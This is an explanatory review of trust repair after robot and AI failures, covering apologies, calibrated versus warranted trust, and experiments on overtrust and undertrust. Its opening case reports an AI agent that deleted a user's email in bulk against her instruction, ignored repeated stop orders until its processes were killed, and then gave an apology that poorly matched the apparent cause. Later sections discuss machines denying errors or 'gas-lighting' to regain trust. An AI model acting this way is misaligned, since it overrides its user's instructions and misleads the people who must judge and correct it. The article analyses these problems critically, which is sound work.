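# Trust repair after machine failures: warranted trust or restored use

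## Trust, reliability and reliance after a machine fails

Trust repair is anything a robot or AI system says or does after a failure to regain a person's trust. Designers took the idea from research on how people repair relationships with one another, and they mostly use the same methods: apologies, denials of fault, explanations of what went wrong and promises to do better. People often go back to using the system afterwards. Whether they are right to do so depends on how well it now works, and the repair message may give no information about that.

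A case from February 2026 shows the difficulty. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in a user's accounts with little supervision). She told it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and, according to a post reproduced by Willison (2026), added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Yue typed three orders to stop within about three minutes, but the deletions continued until she ran to the computer and killed the processes. She then asked whether the agent remembered her instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the reply: "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent said it had written a new rule into its memory (show the plan, get approval, then execute) and ended with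 "I'm sorry. It won't happen again."

By Yue's account, the cause was compaction. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw condenses the older parts of a long conversation into a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent's quoted reply doesn't mention compaction and fits that cause badly, because it describes a rule that the agent knew and broke. The new rule might still help. If the agent really saved it, and the saved copy returns to the model's context after every compaction, then asking for approval no longer depends on one line in a chat. If either condition fails, the next large inbox may cause the same failure. Yue can't tell from the apology whether both conditions hold, because it would read the same either way.

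Even the cause was not fully settled. Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files. In a post reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one.

### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often a system does a given task correctly under given conditions, so a good record on one job may not predict its reliability on another. OpenClaw had handled a small test inbox well for weeks before Yue gave it a different job, and she said afterwards that this success had made her overconfident.

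Trust is a person's belief that the system will do the task, together with a willingness to be exposed to its errors. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review, defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the system's advice or handing it the task. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Lee and See describe a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

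People also rely on things they do not much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measurement, points out that someone with a low opinion of a system may have to use it anyway, as a nurse might when a hospital replaces paper drug charts with software. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted their instructors and teaching assistants to be accurate, but social anxiety and fear of judgement often kept them from asking. They relied instead on AI systems, whose answers they trusted less. Users' return after an apology is therefore weak evidence that they trust the system, and even weaker evidence that their trust is warranted.

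Some sociologists would not use the word "trust" for robots. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that people only rely on robots, because trust between people requires the possibility of betrayal, and a robot can disappoint but cannot betray. The paper then proposes a wider notion of trust that would cover machines. Even if people only rely on robots, they still expect something of them and can expect too much or too little, so the question of accuracy remains.

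### Appropriate reliance

Lee and See wrote their review because people rely on automation both too much and too little. Pilots trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. By contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See use the established terms misuse, for relying on automation beyond its capabilities, and disuse, for rejecting capabilities it has. In single decisions, the corresponding errors are over-reliance, which means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right.

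Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They argue that no one can build completely reliable automation, and that a person who knows what a system can and cannot do may achieve more with it than either would alone. Trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's reliability. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust is trust below it.

Besides the right overall level, trust needs what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity is how closely it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. A user who learns from Yue's case that a very long input can wipe out a standing instruction could keep using the agent on small inboxes but not on large ones. That user's average trust might hardly change.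 An apology doesn't help with this because it contains no information about where the danger lies.

It also matters whether the fault is still there. Lee and See distinguish acute failures, after which the system returns to its old capability, from chronic ones, such as a software bug, which leave a lasting deficiency. In the experiments they review, trust fell and then recovered after acute failures, but after chronic ones it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. Compaction looks like a chronic fault, because OpenClaw uses it in any long conversation, and The Daily Star mentions other users who have lost days of context to it. Saying "It won't happen again" is appropriate after an acute failure, or after a chronic one that somebody has fixed.

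### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Suppose a delivery robot fails, and the user then puts its chance of success at 60 per cent when the true figure is 80. An apology raises the user's estimate to 80, so the user's trust is now calibrated. But if the robot plays the same apology after every failure, and the user would have ended up at 80 even if the true figure had been 50, the estimate is correct only by luck.

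*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Applied to reliability, this means that warranted trust would fall if the reliability fell. Their example is a model with a polished interface. A user who judges the model by its polish will often be right, because a well-funded project can pay for both polish and good predictions. But if someone secretly made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, that user's trust would not change, so it is unwarranted even when it is accurate.

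The definition comes with a test:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how well it really works, by handicapping it, improving it or even replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure trust again.

How much trust changes when a machine's trustworthiness changes indicates how much of that trust was warranted. Testing this for trust repair is demanding, because an experimenter would have to give the same apology for a robot whose fault has been corrected and for one whose fault has not, then see whether users trust the two differently.

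Lucky trust does no harm while the machine stays reliable. Jacovi and colleagues accept that people can place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model and not be disappointed. The trouble starts when reliability changes, through a software update or simply a bigger inbox, because nothing makes the user's trust change with it. Warranted trust can also be miscalibrated. If a user's estimate follows the robot's record faithfully but is always ten points too high, the robot's reliability causes the user's trust, but the user still trusts it too much.

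Researchers have not consistently distinguished calibrated trust from warranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues note that some use "calibrated" for what they themselves call "warranted". In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found that calibrated trust was the most common term, used in 16 of them, while warranted trust was used in 6. Both terms had competing definitions. In their own scheme, trust can be appropriate without being warranted. A report that an apology improved calibration may therefore mean only that the average user's trust ended up near the right level.

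Distrust, like trust, can be warranted or unwarranted, and *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) distinguishes all four cases. If a user has become wary because of a fault that persists, the wariness is warranted, and a message that persuades the user to abandon it is harmful.

### Four repair strategies and two kinds of failure

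Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), describe four standard strategies. An apology expresses remorse and admits guilt, openly or by implication. A denial rejects blame and points to an outside cause. An explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise states good intentions for future behavior. Their search found 22 studies of physical robots. The table gives their sample sentences and the number of studies they list under each plain effect on trust. Other studies looked at what the effect depends on, such as timing or the severity of the failure.

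| Strategy | Sample sentence | Repaired trust | Did not repair it | Damaged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry I did that" | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Denial | "I didn't mess up ... something else must have happened" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation | "I see, my sensors were not calibrated so I missed the object." | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Promise | "I promise I'll do this correctly next time" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

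These numbers are far too small to rank the strategies. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), in a later summary of the field, lists an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective repairs. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert with repeated failures, in which no strategy restored trust to its level before the first failure. All of these results concern how much trust returned, and they don't establish how much should have returned.

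Real messages tend to mix the strategies. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), one of the long explanations for a wrong delivery attributes the error to a smudge on the robot's cameras, adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens, and promises that the mistake won't recur. Only the remark about cleaning the lens describes a change that somebody could check. OpenClaw's line about a new rule in its memory also describes such a change.

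A trust violation is an event, usually a failure, in which the system does worse than the user expected. In a failure of competence (Esterwood and Robert say "ability"), the system makes an unintended mistake. In a failure of integrity, it falls short of the honesty or ethical consistency the user expected. Experimenters have staged this by having a robot promise not to act against a teammate and then do so. Esterwood and Robert add failures of benevolence, which suggest ill will, but found no robot study that had explicitly examined them.

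*When Robots Say No* cites a finding that an apology can help when people attribute a robot's error to a lack of competence. It also describes an experiment in which a robot departed from a person's instruction and then blamed its integrity, its ability or outside factors, or gave no explanation. Blaming outside factors repaired trust best, and blaming integrity repaired it least. The most effective explanation need not be true, so a designer who cared only about regaining trust could have a reason to make the robot give a false one.

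Yue's case shows how easily failures of competence and integrity can be confused. The cause was a summary that dropped a line, which points to a failure of competence, but in its reply the agent confessed to a failure of integrity. The difference matters a lot to Yue in practice, because she can plan around an agent that predictably loses instructions in long sessions, whereas an agent that remembers a rule and breaks it anyway might do so at any time.

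### Four views of repair

Writers disagree about what trust repair is for and whether machines should attempt it. Advocates of restoring use worry about disuse and consider repair successful if people return to a helpful machine. Those who want trust to match reliability don't think that is enough, and would have a system lower a user's trust whenever it is too high. Critics of machine remorse question whether something that feels no regret and suffers no consequences can apologise at all, however accurate the resulting trust. Others see repair as manipulation and question whether a company that profits from a user's return may use social pressure to bring it about, even if the user would be right to give the machine another chance.

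## The case for restoring use after a failure

Supporters of restoring use argue that people harm themselves when they give up on a good machine. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a person working alone is right in 80. If the person sees the aid make one silly mistake and stops consulting it, they will get ten more cases wrong in every hundred. A doctor who no longer believes a diagnostic aid may reject a correct diagnosis. A message that brings the user back prevents such errors. Supporters therefore see it as a service to the user and think it hardly matters whether it is an apology, an excuse or a sad face.

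There is good experimental evidence that people turn down machines that outperform them, but much less evidence that repair messages get people to use a machine again when they should.

Armed forces have a particular interest in the problem and backed some of the older experiments on disuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. It uses "algorithm aversion" to mean premature distrust of automated outputs, and lists it with over-reliance among the worries about military AI. It also notes that evidence on how militaries interact with AI is still limited.

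### Choosing oneself over a better aid

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students looked for a soldier in photographs of terrain. Each student saw about 200 slides for three-quarters of a second each. Roughly half the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. For each slide, students decided whether a soldier was there and rated their confidence before seeing the result from a "contrast detector", a computer routine that supposedly scanned the picture for contrasts suggesting a person.

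After the slides, the experimenters told some of the students how many errors they and the detector had made. They then offered each student 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten randomly chosen trials, and the student chose whether to be scored on their own decisions or the detector's. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had made far fewer errors than they had, 81 per cent chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of participants ignored an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

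The money at stake was small. A student with 40 errors in 200 slides, offered a detector with 20, could expect about $4.00 from their own answers and $4.50 from the detector's. Some students may have been willing to give up fifty cents to rely on themselves. Still, most students chose the option with the lower expected payoff, even though they could see the error counts.

The best argument for restoring use is that accurate information doesn't always correct disuse. Telling people how reliable the system is, the obvious honest remedy, sometimes works. Dzindolet and colleagues mention research on the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm because it has given false warnings before. In that research, publicising the alarm's trustworthiness helped. But the students with the coupons had the true figures, and most of them still chose wrongly. If a friendly apology brings people back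 when accurate figures don't, the apology leaves them better off, even though an unreliable aid could have delivered the same one.

For that to work, though, low trust has to be the reason for the refusal, and often it may not be. When students in one of the experiments explained their choice in writing, 23 per cent said they trusted the aid less than themselves. Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, separate two mistakes that look the same from outside. In an appraisal error, the operator can't tell whether the machine or the alternative is more likely to succeed. In an intent error, the operator knows and disregards it. They suspected that competition with the machine causes some intent errors, and called these "John Henry effects" after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill.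 To test this, they told operators how many errors each party had made. Some operators then chose between themselves and the machine, and others between another person and the machine. Disuse was higher when the alternative was the operator's own performance. An apology has no lost trust to restore if the operator believes the figures and wants to beat the machine anyway.

It also matters whether people see the machine's answer before or after giving their own. In a companion experiment with the same kind of slides, the students saw the detector's answer first. The detector was accurate 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The students were wrong on 27 per cent of the slides where the detector was wrong, and on 13 per cent of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues read this as more over-reliance than under-reliance, whatever the detector's accuracy. Much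 the same task therefore produced disuse when people answered first and misuse when they saw the detector's answer first. A chatbot that answers a question before its user has thought about it resembles the arrangement that produced misuse, so a designer can't assume that people who have watched a system fail are now using it too little.

### Why an easy error does the most damage

The coupon experiments came after 200 slides, so they don't show that people stop using an aid because of one bad mistake. In more directly relevant research, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a simulated system with an aid that identified faults. They found that the aid's failures affected trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did, so a single failure can undo the effect of several correct recommendations.

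Whether a machine fails at an easy or a difficult task also matters. In two target-detection experiments, some people worked with an aid that erred on easy trials and others with an aid that erred only on difficult ones. The people whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid had missed a target or reported one that wasn't there.

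Part of the explanation is probably that people notice errors on easy pictures. When a soldier is standing in the open, the user knows the right answer and sees when the aid gets it wrong. When the soldier is behind a bush, the user is often unsure, so many of the aid's mistakes and the user's own go unnoticed. A person keeping a rough mental tally will then count most of the aid's easy errors and few of their own hard ones, and will seem more accurate than the aid even when the aid is better overall.

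People may also reason that anything that fails on an easy case must be useless on a hard one. This is usually a sensible inference about other people, because what is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for another. It is much weaker for a contrast detector, which could miss a soldier in plain view whose uniform matches the brightness of the grass but might detect a well-hidden one with a sharp shadow.

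As a result, users distrust the aid in the wrong cases. Someone whose aid fails on easy pictures can safely overrule it there, since they can see the answer. But they now disagree with it on the difficult pictures, where they need its help. The specificity that Lee and See ask for would serve them best, with low trust on the easy cases and higher trust on the hard ones. Information about the aid's limits might produce that. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that people who saw an aid err came to distrust even a reliable one unless they had an explanation for its errors.

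A strong reaction to an obvious error is sometimes justified, because a user who knows little about a system may learn from one absurd answer that it is broken or was never meant for the job. Failures also don't always drive people away. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could set each of three subsystems to manual or automatic control. One subsystem failed from time to time, but participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure. Some simply preferred manual control and others preferred automation.

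### What repair achieves, and for whom

Restoring use helps people only if their trust after the failure has fallen below the system's reliability. If their trust is still at or above that level, a repair message makes them less accurate. Experimenters could test whether trust has fallen too low by asking people how often they expect the system to be right and comparing their answers with the true rate. They could also, as the coupon experiments suggest, offer people a choice whose better option depends on the system's reliability. Either way, the experiment needs a group that receives no repair, because trust may recover by itself.

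None of the repair results below shows that trust had fallen too far, because most only compare trust after the repair message with trust before the failure, or with trust in a system that gave no message.

Trust repair messages work little better than silence, which is discouraging even if the only goal is to get people using robots again. Esterwood and Robert combined 22 robot studies with 3,763 participants, all of which included a condition without repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that repair had a statistically significant effect and that apologies and explanations worked best. But Esterwood described the effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and called for a change of direction. If people do trust robots too little after failures, the usual messages do very little to correct that.

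Trust is even harder to repair after repeated failures. In one of Esterwood and Robert's experiments, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes, and none of the four standard repair strategies fully restored how trustworthy they thought it was. In the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!*, Esterwood concludes that a robot that has adapted and could now do better may never get the chance, and its benefits are then lost. Robert adds that workers who bypass the robot may perform worse and could even lose their jobs as a result.

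Yet Esterwood also says that a robot should have mastered a new task before it tries to regain people's trust. That advice makes repair conditional on reliability, which is a better rule than restoring use whether or not the robot is reliable. It also casts doubt on full repair as a goal. A user whose trust returned to its original level after three mistakes would have learned nothing from them. That is right only if the mistakes revealed nothing new about the robot, or if somebody had since fixed their cause.

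Esterwood and Robert ran a separate experiment with 100 participants, reported in *Having the Right Attitude* (2022). In a virtual warehouse, a robot picked ten boxes and the participant checked each serial number against the correct one. The robot picked the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth tries, so it was 70 per cent reliable. They chose that rate because earlier research had found that automation improves performance only when it is more than 67 per cent reliable. After each error, the robot either gave one of the four kinds of message, such as "I'll do better next time and get the right box", or stayed silent.

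At each of the three errors, someone keeping count would have found that the robot had been right on exactly two-thirds of the boxes so far. A person who started with no firm opinion had no more reason to think badly of the robot after the third error than after the first, but one who expected near-perfection had good reason to keep lowering their estimate. The questionnaire measured how far trust fell, which can't show whether someone's final estimate of the robot's accuracy was above or below 70 per cent.

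The task's scoring also shows that more trust isn't always what a user needs. Participants gained a point for loading a correct box and lost one for loading a wrong box, and rejecting a box didn't affect the score. Rejecting everything would score 0, approving everything 4, and checking every box 7. So the robot was well worth using, but a message that persuaded people to stop checking would have lowered their score by up to three points. The effect of the messages depended on how people already felt about working with robots, especially for promises. This dependence was strongest after the second error.

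### A sad face and a second chance

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, December 2025) describes an experiment with a more emotional repair. Thirty students at Virginia Tech worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it reported how many bricks were left in storage. In each task it first succeeded and showed a happy face. Later it failed, as scripted, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 at every stage.

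| Average trust | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After apology and sad face | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |
| Share of lost trust recovered | 44% | 38% |

In the fetching task, the failure lowered trust in the robot by 19.5 points, and trust rose by 8.6 points after the apology, which is 44 per cent of the loss. That percentage depends on the baseline. Average trust was 65.3 before anyone had worked with the robot, when the students had only read a short description of it, and measured from there the recovery after the first apology was complete. Neither baseline shows how much trust the robot deserved. It had succeeded once and failed once in each task. If the scores are read as expected success rates (a liberty, since the scale covers much else), trust was already slightly above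 that record straight after each failure, and the apology raised it further.

Every student received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it. This gap is serious because Esterwood and Robert cite experiments in which a robot fetched the wrong item or gave bad advice, and trust was no different after an apology than after silence.

The detailed ratings suggest that people judged the robot's manners and its ability partly separately. After the fetching failure, ratings of its competence and consistency fell to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s, while ratings of its warmth fell to the mid-60s and recovered to the high 70s. The rise in warmth makes sense because the apology gave evidence of friendliness, but the smaller rise in competence is harder to justify because the apology gave no evidence of skill.

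Naderi and colleagues also looked separately at the five students with the least favourable attitudes to robots. Supporters of restoring use should most want to reach people like these, since they seem most likely to reject a good machine. After the first failure, the apology lowered these students' trust further. Five people are far too few to settle anything, but the result does not support the idea that emotional repair helps those who undertrust.

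### Chatbots that correct themselves

A system can also repair trust by correcting its mistake, which helps the user whether or not trust returns. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to talk with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk about food and daily life. During a conversation about health, Drew told them something false, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later they received a correction from Drew itself, a web page or an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

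The three groups gave up the false belief about equally but differed in what they thought of Drew. On a seven-point scale, participants whom Drew had corrected rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 on average, compared with 4.79 in the Dr. Kerry group and 4.76 in the web page group. The gap in expertise ratings was similar. One participant in the Dr. Kerry group decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a wish to lie.

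For someone who wants people to keep using helpful chatbots, this is the most attractive result from the three experiments on messages after a failure that reported detailed ratings, because users got both the truth and a reason to stay. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility. But they didn't measure trust before the correction, and every group received one, so we can't tell from the scores whether self-correction repaired trust, prevented a loss or only reduced it. They also didn't measure how often Drew was right in general, so either score, 5.59 or 4.79, might be closer to the trust Drew warranted.

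Several participants took the correction as a sign that Drew learns from its mistakes, and one said this made them trust its statements more. That would be reasonable if Drew had found the error itself, since catching mistakes is part of being reliable. But the experimenters had planned both the false statement and the correction, so Drew had shown no ability to notice errors. Participants who expected its next answer to be better had no good reason to.

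## The case for lowering trust as well as raising it

Restoring use is the wrong aim when people already trust a machine more than its reliability justifies. Weeks of success on a small test inbox had made Summer Yue overconfident in her agent before it deleted any mail. It would have helped to warn her that the agent had no track record on an inbox as large as the one she was about to give it.

Researchers who want trust to match reliability therefore study trust dampening alongside trust repair. Trust dampening is anything a system says or does to lower trust that is too high. Some experiments have found that a well-timed warning improves people's decisions. But timing a warning well is hard because the system needs reasonably accurate estimates of its own reliability and of how much its user trusts it.

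### Following a robot that has already failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known evidence of overtrust after a failure. A robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, a hidden researcher steered the robot into the wrong room and made it circle twice before it reached the right one, according to *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016). Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving by the marked doorway they had come in through.

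The team then tested worse failures on other volunteers. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. For others, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most of these people did not take the safe way out, and some headed for the dark room even though furniture blocked it.

Participants may have had reasons to follow the robot other than trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers considered whether people sensed that they weren't in real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the study. In the same team's earlier experiments in virtual environments, people did not follow a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that a feeling of real danger may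 increase overtrust, perhaps because frightened people hand over responsibility. Nobody has shown which explanation is right.

A message that lowers people's trust in a machine may not reduce their reliance on it. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues describe an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made odd requests, some of which meant damaging property or leaking information. People rated the erratic robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were just as willing to do what it asked.

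Robinette's participants doubted the robot only when it made an obvious error during the emergency itself, not when it had performed badly a few minutes earlier. If that holds more widely, a warning is most likely to work when it comes as the person is deciding and concerns that decision.

### Repair for undertrust, dampening for overtrust

de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, offer the fullest account of how a machine might do both jobs. They took the idea from John Gottman's research on couples, which identified ways of repairing trust when it was too low and of dampening it when it was too high. In their theory, a robot should repair trust when a teammate trusts it too little and dampen trust when a teammate trusts it too much.

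To do so, the robot needs an estimate of its own performance and a model of what its teammate believes about that performance. If it concludes the teammate is mistaken, it can offer an explanation, an apology or a warning. The theory describes what such a robot should do, but not yet how to build one. De Visser and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure trust, and say the model isn't ready to run as software.

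The theory also includes relationship equity, a running total of the good and bad exchanges between two teammates. A team with a large positive balance should withstand a failure that would badly damage a newer or unhappier one. This is plausible when the balance comes from good work, because one error means less after a hundred successes. But jokes and small talk also add to the balance. A charming robot could build goodwill that protects it from the consequences of its errors, and its teammates' trust would then be less warranted than before.

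### Four cases

De Visser and colleagues sort situations by whether the robot expected a trust violation and whether one happened. They name these situations with terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people and instruments tell signals from noise.

| | A violation happens | No violation happens |
|---|---|---|
| **The robot expected one** | Hit: lower expectations beforehand, and refer back to the warning afterwards | False alarm: the warning may prompt useful guidance, but needless warnings can reduce trust over time |
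| **The robot did not expect one** | Miss: repair trust | Correct rejection: do nothing in particular, though general openness helps |

Suppose a warehouse robot detects dirt on its camera and warns a worker that it may misread labels. If it then misreads one, the warning counts as a hit. The worker learns that the camera is unreliable today and that the robot can detect when it is likely to fail. The second lesson is valuable because the worker can now relax a little when the robot gives no warning.

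If the robot misreads a label with a camera it had assessed as clean, that is a miss. De Visser and colleagues think misses may be the most common of the four cases, and the one where robots most need to repair trust. But a miss gives the worker a new reason for doubt, since it shows that the robot can fail without detecting it. Trust repair is appropriate only if the worker's trust has fallen further than this failure justifies.

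False alarms are harder to identify than the table suggests. If a robot warns that it has a 30 per cent chance of misreading a label and then reads it correctly, the warning was not mistaken, because about seven in ten such readings should be correct. Only a long record can show whether the robot warns too often, and a robot that treated each success as a false alarm would learn to stop giving accurate warnings.

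A more serious problem is that errors nobody notices can count as correct rejections, which require no particular action from the robot. This is because De Visser and colleagues define a violation as a mismatch between how the robot appears to perform and how much someone trusts it. They deal with this separately, by saying that a machine should also dampen trust after a mistake that its users have missed. In the warehouse, the robot would have to report that it had put the wrong box on the last lorry, which it can only do if it checks its own work afterwards.

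Under the theory, a machine should also dampen trust after a lucky success, because unusually good performance leads people to expect too much next time. If a program identifies a bird correctly but rated two species almost equally likely, it should tell the user that its answer was close to a guess.

People seem to learn a lot from a single success. In the brick-fetching experiment by Naderi and colleagues, one successful delivery raised average trust by 11 points. If we again read the scores as expected success rates, that rise would make sense for someone whose earlier opinion rested on about two deliveries. The robot's makers could have tested it hundreds of times and know far more about its record than a new user can, so they can tell the user how little one delivery proves.

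### What counts as repair

The paper ends its theory with a list of things a machine could do or say. Some entries under dampening overlap with those under transparency, which can raise or lower trust.

| Purpose | Methods in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| Repair | Apologise (alone, with a promise to improve, while faulting another party or a process, or just before the next similar task); deny fault (alone, or while faulting another party or a process); recognise or explain the cause without accepting fault; claim to be in control; claim expertise; play down the severity; blame someone else; state that no error occurred ("gas-lighting") |
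| Dampening | Warn of poor performance in present conditions; express low confidence about the current task; name tasks it can't do; set out its capabilities and limits; ask for help; warn early enough for a teammate to take over |
| Transparency | Show past performance; adjust feedback to the operator's biases; show uncertainty; offer ways to check its work; make clear which mode it is in; point out situations that need immediate action; explain why it fails; mimic the user's social behaviour; be polite or humanlike |
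| Explanation | Say how likely an answer is to be right, judging by similar cases; say why it gave this answer and not another |

De Visser and colleagues define repair as behaviour "aimed at increasing trustworthiness" and at opening up the other party's trust. Since a robot doesn't become more capable by talking, "trustworthiness" here must mean how trustworthy it seems. Because the definition refers only to the aim, it doesn't require the message to be true, the person's trust to have been too low, or the resulting trust to be accurate.

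That is why the list includes gas-lighting. If a robot puts the wrong box on a lorry and tells a suspicious worker that it made no mistake, the worker's trust may rise. If it does, the robot has repaired trust by that definition. Blaming a colleague or calling the error trivial could work in the same way. The authors are listing what machines could do, not recommending deception, and they assume in their theory that teammates are sincere and benevolent. But the definition doesn't rule out the dishonest methods, so a designer could still choose one from the repair row.

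Under the theory, the same error can also call for opposite responses. If nobody has noticed the wrong box, the robot should reveal the mistake to lower trust. If the worker has noticed it and lost too much trust, any item in the repair row would count as a remedy, including denying the mistake. Designers could avoid this by requiring every message to be true and then using the level of trust to choose which truths the robot emphasises.

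Some of the transparency methods have a similar problem. A car that imitates its owner's driving style, or a polite machine, may well be more pleasant to use, but users can't learn from either quality how often the machine is right.

### Stating uncertainty before a failure

The simplest way to dampen trust is to have a system report how certain its advice is. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, tested this with videos of a search through two abandoned buildings. A small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor. In one building it gave plain advice, such as that the environment was clear, and in the other it added a figure, such as "with 70% certainty". On the second floor of each building, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then came across a thief or a smoking bomb. The researchers ran the experiment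 with 64 civilians and repeated it with 65 soldiers.

Before the error, the civilians trusted the two drones about equally, with a difference of only 0.04 points on a six-point scale, so giving a figure hadn't dampened their trust. After the error, trust in the drone that had given a figure was 0.43 points higher than trust in the other, and it was still 0.35 points higher after the last piece of advice. The dampening effect that Kox and colleagues describe was therefore a smaller fall in trust after the error.

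A smaller fall in trust is reasonable if the drone's stated certainty was accurate. Advice given with 70 per cent certainty should be wrong three times in ten, so one error gives little reason to think worse of the drone. But the experimenters scripted the figures, and the drone gave only three pieces of advice in each building, so nobody could tell whether 70 per cent was right. A drone that was correct 40 per cent of the time could have given the same figure and lost just as little trust.

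The soldiers also trusted the uncertain drone more overall, by 3.54 points to 3.35, but the uncertainty figure didn't significantly reduce the fall in their trust. Half of each group also heard an apology that blamed a faulty sensor and ended with "I am sorry this put you in danger". Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after the apology and by 0.34 without one. Among soldiers the apology had no significant effect, and some of them said afterwards that a colleague would normally admit to being wrong but wouldn't say sorry. An effect that is significant in one group but not in the other may not really differ between them, so these differences are uncertain.

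Kox and colleagues also describe a driving experiment that gives better evidence of accurate trust. Drivers of an automated car who could see how uncertain it was spent more time on other tasks than drivers who couldn't, yet they took back control faster when they needed to. A general rise or fall in trust couldn't have produced both results, which suggest that the drivers adjusted their reliance to how well the car was driving.

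### Adapting to high and low trust

A system could also choose what to say based on how much its user trusts it at that moment. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with medical doctors diagnosing patients and graduates answering school science questions. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

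In most of the experiments, the researchers simulated the AI and controlled its accuracy. One version was right 71 per cent of the time and gave accurate confidence figures. Another, which only the graduates used, was right 64 per cent of the time and overstated its confidence.

The doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes well. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8 per cent for doctors with less trust. Doctors with low trust rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent for doctors with more trust.

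Srinivasan and Thomason then changed what the AI did when a participant's trust was low or high. If trust was below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. If trust was above 8, it gave a counter-explanation, a reason its answer might be wrong. Other versions used delays instead. The table gives the results for the moments when trust was at the relevant extreme, with ranges across groups and versions of the AI.

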